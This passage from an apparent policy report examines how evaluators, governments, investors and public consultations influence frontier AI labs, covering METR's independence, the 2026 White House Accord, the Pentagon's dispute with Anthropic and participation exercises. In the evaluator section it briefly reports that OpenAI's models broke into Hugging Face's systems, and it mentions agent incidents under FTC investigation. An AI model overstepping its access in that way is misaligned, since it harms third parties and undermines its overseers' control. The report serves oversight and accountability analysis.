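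Critics suspect that the money already favours groups the labs like. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's staff may instead have refused because they thought a pause was a bad strategy, and the public evidence does not show which explanation is right. Either way, groups that want to stop the labs get less money than groups that want to test their models. Coefficient has said that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

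### Can an evaluator afford to offend a lab?

Evaluators that refuse a lab's money are still not independent of it, because the lab can end their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden and now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

The best evidence for her view comes from METR and Redwood themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let them investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing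 else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped what they wrote and redacted.

METR's defenders can reply that nobody outside Anthropic could have measured the acceleration without access, and that few people know how to do the work. They can also point to METR's criticism of Anthropic in May and November. That criticism is good evidence that METR will reject a lab's conclusions. It is weaker evidence about tone and emphasis, which METR and Redwood admit to adjusting, or about whether a lab would invite a less friendly evaluator.

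Evaluators and lab safety teams also tend to share assumptions and worry about the same dangers, such as loss of control and biological weapons. Cotra, for example, came from Open Philanthropy. Even an honest evaluator with this background might neglect questions that a labour economist or a privacy lawyer would ask first.

Company auditors face a similar conflict, since the businesses they check pay their fees. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to their clients, required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Independent directors, rather than the chief executive, must choose the auditor.

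Medicine shows why publication rights matter. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in journals. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 had appeared. Of the other 36, only three had appeared as negative, 11 had appeared in a way that made them look positive, and 22 had not appeared at all. An AI lab that can block first-tier reviews could produce the same distortion without altering any report. US law now requires companies to register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and to post their results.

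| | US company audits | US drug trials | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Usually the drug company | Donors; labs give access and computing credit |
| Financial ties | Auditors may not own the client's shares | Companies must disclose researchers' large shareholdings to the FDA | METR bars gifts from labs and their staff |
| Who outside can see the full evidence | The inspectors of audit firms | The FDA | METR's team, within agreed limits |
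| If the verdict is bad | The company may be unable to file valid accounts | The FDA can refuse to approve the drug | Nothing follows automatically |

METR's funding rules are stricter than those in auditing or medicine. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it. The evaluators are much weaker in the last two rows of the table. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot tell its inspectors to leave.

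Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena METR's full report, which would let officials see the evidence without giving it to rivals. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the labs over a series of agent incidents, already plans to demand testimony from METR, according to AI Central.

### Where capability thresholds came from

The safety community's clearest success is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A lab might set one at the point where a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The lab tests each new model, and if the model reaches the threshold, the lab must add the stronger safeguards before release.

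METR, then called ARC Evals, developed this idea into what it named a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The company's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and said that it had inspired Anthropic's approach. The credit was specific, which makes it less likely to have been mere politeness, and no law required such a policy. Anthropic's founders already worried about dangerous models and might have devised something similar without METR, but there is strong evidence that METR influenced the policy's form and probably its timing.

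The case is weaker for the other labs. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI published its threshold policy that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. By February 2025 METR could also list policies from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Governments and competition therefore probably did more than METR to spread the practice, although the British government's guidance had adopted the same basic idea.

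The thresholds have sometimes constrained Anthropic. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, and its filters on biology questions have frustrated legitimate users. But Anthropic also loosened its commitments. In 2023 it promised to define each level of safeguards, including its early-warning tests, before reaching the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it released Opus 4 without publishing those detailed tests for the next level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version did define the next level's thresholds.

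METR could persuade Anthropic to adopt a policy but had no power to stop the company from revising it. When Karnofsky led the revision in 2026, he argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He had spent years funding AI safety research but was writing as an Anthropic employee.

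## What hold do governments, investors and big customers have?

Governments can fine a lab, restrict its exports or cancel its contracts. Investors can refuse to fund it, and cloud companies can refuse to rent it chips. METR and other evaluators have no formal power over a lab. Officials and investors also dine with lab leaders, so when a lab does what they want, it can be hard to tell whether persuasion or their formal power made the difference.

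Italy's data protection authority changed OpenAI's conduct mostly by using its legal power. On 31 March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. A few days later Altman spoke by video to the regulators, who then published a list of demands. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks without the Italian market. By then it had explained more fully how it used personal data, given Europeans a form for objecting to training on theirs, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. These changes closely matched the regulators' list.

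In 2026 the Trump administration asked the labs for voluntary promises while also using some of its strongest powers, which makes the two harder to separate in Washington.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted a lunch on AI at the White House. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, obtained a list of 31 people who had confirmed:

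| Group | Who was on the list |
|---|---|
| Companies that build or host AI models | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jeff Bezos (Amazon) |
| Chip makers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Hock Tan (Broadcom), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron) |
| Other technology companies | Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Bill McDermott (ServiceNow), Brandon Rahbar Daniels (Exiger) |
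| Investors | David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar", Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya |
| Government | Trump, Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and nine appointed officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries |

Altman was at OpenAI's annual conference in San Francisco, so Brockman took his place at Trump's AI luncheon. Trump later posted a seating chart with 34 places. He sat between Musk and Huang, and Amodei was at the far end of the table, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear*.

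Nobody on the list came from a trade union, church, consumer group or university. It also included nobody from METR or any other independent evaluator, although the document the companies signed that day was mainly about outside checks. The only elected politicians on the list were three Republicans.

The one-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered the government to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted at length:

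1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

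The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement. NDTV Profit noted that it also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, called this gap a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but Arthur Andersen's work for Enron suggests she is right to worry about companies choosing their own auditors. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies marking only their own. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

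The accord also had no deadlines until officials met the six companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reported the dates. A company that misses a deadline would be embarrassed, but the accord still provides no other consequence.

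It is hard to say how much the accord required the signatories to change. Anthropic already had a safety committee on its board and was weeks away from giving laptops to METR's staff, and OpenAI had said earlier in September that it would admit evaluators. Most of the accord's four layers described things these two companies were already doing or had promised to do. The accord may require more change from xAI and Meta. Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir sent people to the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

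### A seat at a state dinner

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg started thinking about the accord the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat beside Johnson, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Afterwards he spoke to Huang about principles that the main companies could all accept, then sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped to bring the other executives in, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

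This account relies partly on an anonymous source, but the accord's text supports it. The accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg had argued almost the same thing in public earlier that month, when he rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg very probably influenced the accord's contents.

Zuckerberg probably did not influence Trump's decision to avoid regulation. The president had long favoured a light touch, and on the morning of the lunch he promised never to "stifle" the technology. Zuckerberg gave him a document, signed by the industry, that put this preference into practice. The dinner helped because the man in the next seat decides which bills reach the floor of the House, and a president can summon the heads of rival companies to one table. The other five signatories might have ignored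 the same draft if it had come from Meta alone.

Amodei also dined with Trump, on the Sunday before the lunch, as Huo (2026), in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, told NPR's listeners. This was a considerable change from earlier in the year, when officials had advised against a meeting. But the accord contains little of what he had asked for that month:

| What Amodei proposed in September | What the accord contains |
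|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Shared safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Regular meetings about standards, and no limits on pace |
| An agreement between democratic and authoritarian states | Nothing |

Altman and Musk had also called for time to let safety measures catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. So three of the six companies that signed had leaders who had just asked for more than they got. OpenAI had gone further in June, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework to govern the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision for Congress, which would have to pass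 the framework.

Amodei was among those who signed the weaker document, but he told reporters that it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with Sacks's declaration that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Refusing would have been awkward for Amodei, whose company was about to sell shares and had spent months in conflict with the administration. He may also have thought a weak common standard was better than none. Both he and Zuckerberg had access to the president, but Zuckerberg, who already agreed with the president, got his way.

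International limits were even less likely. During Xi's visit, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to do more with China while the United States was ahead.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Officials are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These groups will comment on the policy after six companies have signed its main document.

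### Who decides when a model comes out?

The administration took a firmer line on the release of models after starting with voluntary testing. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. Developers may give the testers versions with weakened safeguards so they can see what a model can do, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

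In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, posed serious cybersecurity risks. Officials then drafted an executive order on giving the government early access to new models. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing it in May because he worried that such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

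That same month the government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export controls, which let officials forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, called this use of the controls unprecedented and a threat to every future frontier model. The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. This was only a request, but a company will take a request more seriously from a government that is prepared to restrict a competitor by law.

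By October outsiders were testing both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so neither step was a lasting ban. The restrictions on Anthropic are the clearer case of influence, because the company had not chosen them. It is unclear what OpenAI would have done with GPT-5.6 without the request, because it also holds models back for its own reasons. On 28 September, the day before the lunch, it postponed Astra 6.1 because the model had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). A release schedule from before the request would show how much the government changed OpenAI's plans.

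In early August the administration finished the detailed framework for its 30-day reviews and decided not to publish it. That week officials discussed the rules at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about this. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised his support for AI but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models.

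There are good reasons for some secrecy, since a published list of tests would help people evade them. But a lab that took part in the discussions can ask what an unclear rule means or argue for changing it, while other labs have to guess at its meaning. The Center for American Progress went further, arguing that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. This argument is strongest for Anthropic, which had already had a much more public quarrel with the same government.

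### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens. Officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that the military already had to obey the law.

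Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

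Anthropic refused, and Trump and Hegseth imposed the ban on federal use and the label. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement to supply classified systems. Altman said the agreement ruled out the same uses, but critics doubted the wording, and within days OpenAI amended it to be more explicit about surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law.

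Anthropic kept its two exceptions and lost revenue. The government used its power as a customer, a regulator and a political opponent all at once, but did not get the decision it wanted. The dispute may have had more effect on other companies. OpenAI got the work within hours, and any lab that now wants a similar clause in a military contract knows how the Pentagon may respond. Outsiders would not know if some labs had quietly dropped such a clause.

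Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. It was also defending a policy that its staff and much of the public supported. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. AI systems had been finding weaknesses in the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and state secrets, and the two labs had told the government about these weaknesses.

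The labs said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause. Two days earlier, at the meeting about the accord, officials and the companies had repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

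The labs' restrictions on access are part of what the agency reportedly wanted, but they are weak evidence that its request had any effect. The labs had raised the alarm themselves and had their own reasons to keep such discoveries away from criminals. A halt to the research would have been better evidence, because the labs would have had to give something up.

In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The agency could not easily defend the order and withdrew it after academics protested. A few years later it got some of what it wanted by asking, when many American researchers agreed to show it their papers before publication. AI labs have more money for lawyers than Davida did, but they also want more from the government, including contracts, export permission and early notice of new rules.

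### Money, chips and cloud contracts

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Google, Meta and xAI run their own large data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some of these suppliers are also shareholders. By the end of 2024 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains models on Amazon's chips, and court documents showed that Google owned about 14% of the company. Neither investor had a vote, and most of Anthropic's strategic partners still hold non-voting shares. But a partner without a vote can decide how quickly to deliver new chips, at what price, and whether to invest in the next funding round.

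Outsiders rarely see these negotiations. The best-documented case is OpenAI's change of legal structure. Since 2019 the company had capped investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December it said that investors providing the amounts it now needed wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the change by the end of the year.

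OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, which removed the caps on investors' returns. Its executives had discussed the idea before the 2024 investment and may have wanted it anyway, so the change can't be credited to SoftBank alone. But the evidence for SoftBank's influence is stronger than for most claims of influence over a lab, because the condition was in writing, $20 billion depended on it, and OpenAI itself gave investors' wishes as the reason.

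Microsoft had a hold of its own because its earlier contracts gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, so the restructuring needed its consent. It came out with about 27% of the company and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return it gave up its right of first refusal to supply the company's computing power. (Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 had already shown how useful a rich partner could be in a crisis.)

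Investors who could withhold money from OpenAI got ordinary shares, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the nonprofit in charge of the business. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the two officials, who could have gone to court to stop it.

In this case investors pushed OpenAI towards a more conventional business. Cases where investors made a frontier lab more cautious are much harder to find. Large shareholders can worry about lawsuits and scandals, but they also want the next model. At Meta, they could not outvote Zuckerberg even if they all agreed.

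Ordinary business customers have less power individually than the Pentagon, but there are far more of them. In early 2023 OpenAI could use data that companies sent through its programming interface to improve its models unless they opted out. Many developers disliked this, and some firms would not send confidential material at all. On 1 March OpenAI changed the default so that it would train on such data only if the customer agreed. Brockman said at the time that the company was trying to become much friendlier to developers. OpenAI gave up a source of training data because these customers were likely to take their business elsewhere. Users of free ChatGPT did not get the same default.

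### Britain and China

British ministers have good contacts at the labs but limited power over them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has advised the government since 2018. The government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and in December that year it signed a partnership with his company that gave British scientists early use of some of its research tools. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models from several labs and employs people who used to work at them, but no law obliges a company to hand over a model before release. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records. The ruling was against the trust rather than DeepMind, but the company acknowledged that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and later published more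 of its health contracts.

The Chinese state can influence its labs more directly. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and the rules require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". Officials also put informal pressure on companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the lab DeepSeek, attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping in February 2025. That August, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of those of the American company Nvidia. Training failed repeatedly even though Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. According to the newspaper's sources, these problems delayed the release by months.

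## What happens when labs ask outsiders for advice?

Unlike governments and investors, most people cannot withhold something that a lab needs, and those without contacts inside usually reach a lab only when it invites them. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have each asked outsiders how their models should behave. They have consulted Brazilians, Kenyans, priests and child psychologists, and have used a few of the answers. In every case the lab chose the questions and made the final decision.

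### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, devised the best-known way to judge such exercises. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she examined federal programmes that promised poor neighbourhoods a part in planning their own renewal. Officials often held meetings and appointed committees, then did what they had already intended. Arnstein argued that participation means little unless it redistributes power, and sorted it into eight rungs. The table adds an invented example from an AI lab for each rung.

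| Rung | What it means | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | The public elects the lab's managers |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the deciding seats | A panel of citizens can block a release |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate decisions | A rule needs the consent of both the lab and a citizens' group |
| 5. Placation | Hand-picked citizens advise, officials decide | A standing advisory council |
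| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions | A survey about a chatbot's answers |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what will happen | The lab publishes its model's rules |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the citizens | A workshop to calm people's fears about AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens for publicity | A council that never meets |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Her examples came from federal programmes, but she noted that churches and universities already faced similar demands for power, and she thought big business would probably be next.

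The ladder measures how much power people hold, but people with little power sometimes change a decision. In Denver, planners saw local shops overcharging poor residents and proposed consumer education classes. The residents were only being consulted, but they explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A high rung also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A public vote on which questions about viruses a chatbot should refuse would rank high on the ladder, but few voters would know any virology.

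### Why labs found it hard

AI companies had little practice at public participation before 2023. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Most approved of involving the public, but few could describe a project of their own. The method they mentioned most often was asking outside specialists to comment on a product.

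The interviewees gave several reasons. Participation takes time and money, and few technical staff had the training to run it. No team was clearly responsible for it, so anyone who took it on got little recognition. Publishing the results might give away commercial information. General-purpose models were also hard to discuss, because people cannot easily say what they want from a system that might do almost anything. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to talk about AI in general, and their company saw no useful result.

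An interviewee at a large company described less innocent obstacles. They recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and said colleagues treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

Their sample was small, and it probably made the industry look better than it was. They sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. Even these people could name few examples, so other teams had probably done less. The interviews describe a period before OpenAI and Anthropic ran their first large experiments, but some of the problems remain.

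### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice and how varied AI-generated pictures of "a CEO" should be. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report in October, about three months after the grants began.

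OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten teams learned after a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democracy chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, Collective Dialogues, worked with American participants to write guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents each supported. But every session included a small group who opposed any limit on what AI may answer, and majority voting overrode them. Several teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could bias the results in a lab's favour.

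OpenAI had defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group discusses a question and then decides it. Its own programme did not meet that definition, because it only consulted participants. OpenAI said in advance that the results would not bind it, at least for now, and that the specific answers mattered less than finding better methods. The programme did lead OpenAI to form a team, Collective Alignment, in January 2024 to gather public views and build them into its models.

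That team later surveyed about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each of them ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Spec. OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

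The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the replies, and it acknowledged that the model ranking them had already learned from human preference data. Arnstein made a related complaint about surveys in the 1960s, in which poor mothers told officials that they most wanted small playgrounds, though most did not know that free health insurance was also possible. OpenAI asked its participants to rank four replies about politics, but not whether it should release a model at all.

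Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a model, and an internal review decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, sets out the main outcomes:

| Subject | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a general audience | Reworded the rule to make clear that it allows such content on any politician, party or topic |
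| Political messages tailored to particular people | Kept its ban, although many participants wanted a looser rule |
| Erotica for consenting adults, which many participants supported | Agreed in principle but postponed it until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI accepted the change that clarified an existing rule and refused or postponed those that would have let ChatGPT do something new. It had a good reason to refuse tailored political messages, because participants judged one request at a time and had no cause to consider what millions of such messages might do to an election. But OpenAI still made the decision, so the survey also belongs on the consultation rung.

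By 2026 the survey had also become a research dataset. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging replies to 986 requests. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, for example, participants wanted the reply to warn of the legal risks. The researchers then asked 982 people to rank new replies to some of the requests. In a little over 60% of individual comparisons, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not OpenAI's. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still lists collective alignment as one of the ways it takes public feedback.

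### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Its usual method, constitutional AI, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the first list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that was also a partner of OpenAI. (Saffron Huang, one of its founders, later joined Anthropic.)

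A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, kept the statements that won broad agreement, and rewrote them as principles.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on access for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often warned against bad behaviour. The method left out the hardest disagreements. For example, participants split over whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the constitution took neither side.

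Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and maths, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, including disability and physical appearance. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the request in a positive way instead of refusing. The results ease the worry that ordinary people would write worse rules than specialists about general values, but they provide little evidence about technical rules, such as which biology questions are dangerous.

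In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this experiment. This was real influence by the report's usual test, since participants had written the idea and the company named its source, but it was one principle among dozens and required almost nothing of the company. Participants came close to a partnership with the researchers within the experiment, but Anthropic only consulted them on the rules for the Claude that customers use. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution, which Amanda Askell and her colleagues wrote with comments from outside experts instead of a public vote.

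### Meta's forums and DeepMind's focus groups

Meta runs Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to try to make sure people know their options before they answer questions. A representative group of people reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. In December 2022 more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds. In October 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Most of them accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human or use their past conversations, as long as people knew about it.

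Meta had launched a set of chatbots with human personalities the month before, so the forum cannot have prompted the launch. The company promised to consider the results but did not commit to following them, and it is much easier to find out what participants thought than to identify a decision that changed as a result. The format has spread, and in 2025 Stanford announced a joint forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Participants in these forums are better informed than people answering an ordinary survey, but they have no more power over what the companies decide.

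Google DeepMind has mostly treated public input as a research topic. It worked with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, on a citizens' jury about decisions made by algorithms, which Groves and colleagues cite as one of the few public examples from before 2023. In 2024 its researchers published a method called STELA. They showed chatbots' replies to members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States and discussed what the participants would want instead. Small discussions reveal reasons that a vote on Polis would miss, but they cannot show how common each view is. The researchers presented STELA as a way to learn about people's values and did not claim that it had set the rules for Gemini. This work was also consultation, and its known results are academic papers.

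### Anthropic and the religious leaders

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christians to its San Francisco headquarters for two days to advise on Claude's moral development. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. Four of them described the visit, which included a private dinner with senior researchers, to reporters for The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?*. The group discussed how Claude should respond to people who were grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God". One participant said they spent most of the time with the team that studies how models work internally.

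Anthropic found some of its summit guests through acquaintances. It invited Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, through a friend of a friend after asking for names. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, got an email. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes both invitations. The other guests reporters named were a Silicon Valley priest who writes about technology and a philosophy professor at the University of Notre Dame. The summit brought in people whose beliefs differ from those of most AI researchers, but the guests we know about were educated professionals, and most already worked on technology or ethics. They also spoke for themselves, since Anthropic, not their churches, chose them.

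In late April Anthropic met Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, it said it had talked to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and planned to involve legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. It did not want Claude to adopt any single tradition's worldview.

The March guests came too late to shape the constitution Anthropic had published in January. They understood their job was to help improve it, but Anthropic said only that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the company's tests. Green recalled that staff in his meeting listened with interest, and that nobody was quite sure what to do with the information afterwards.

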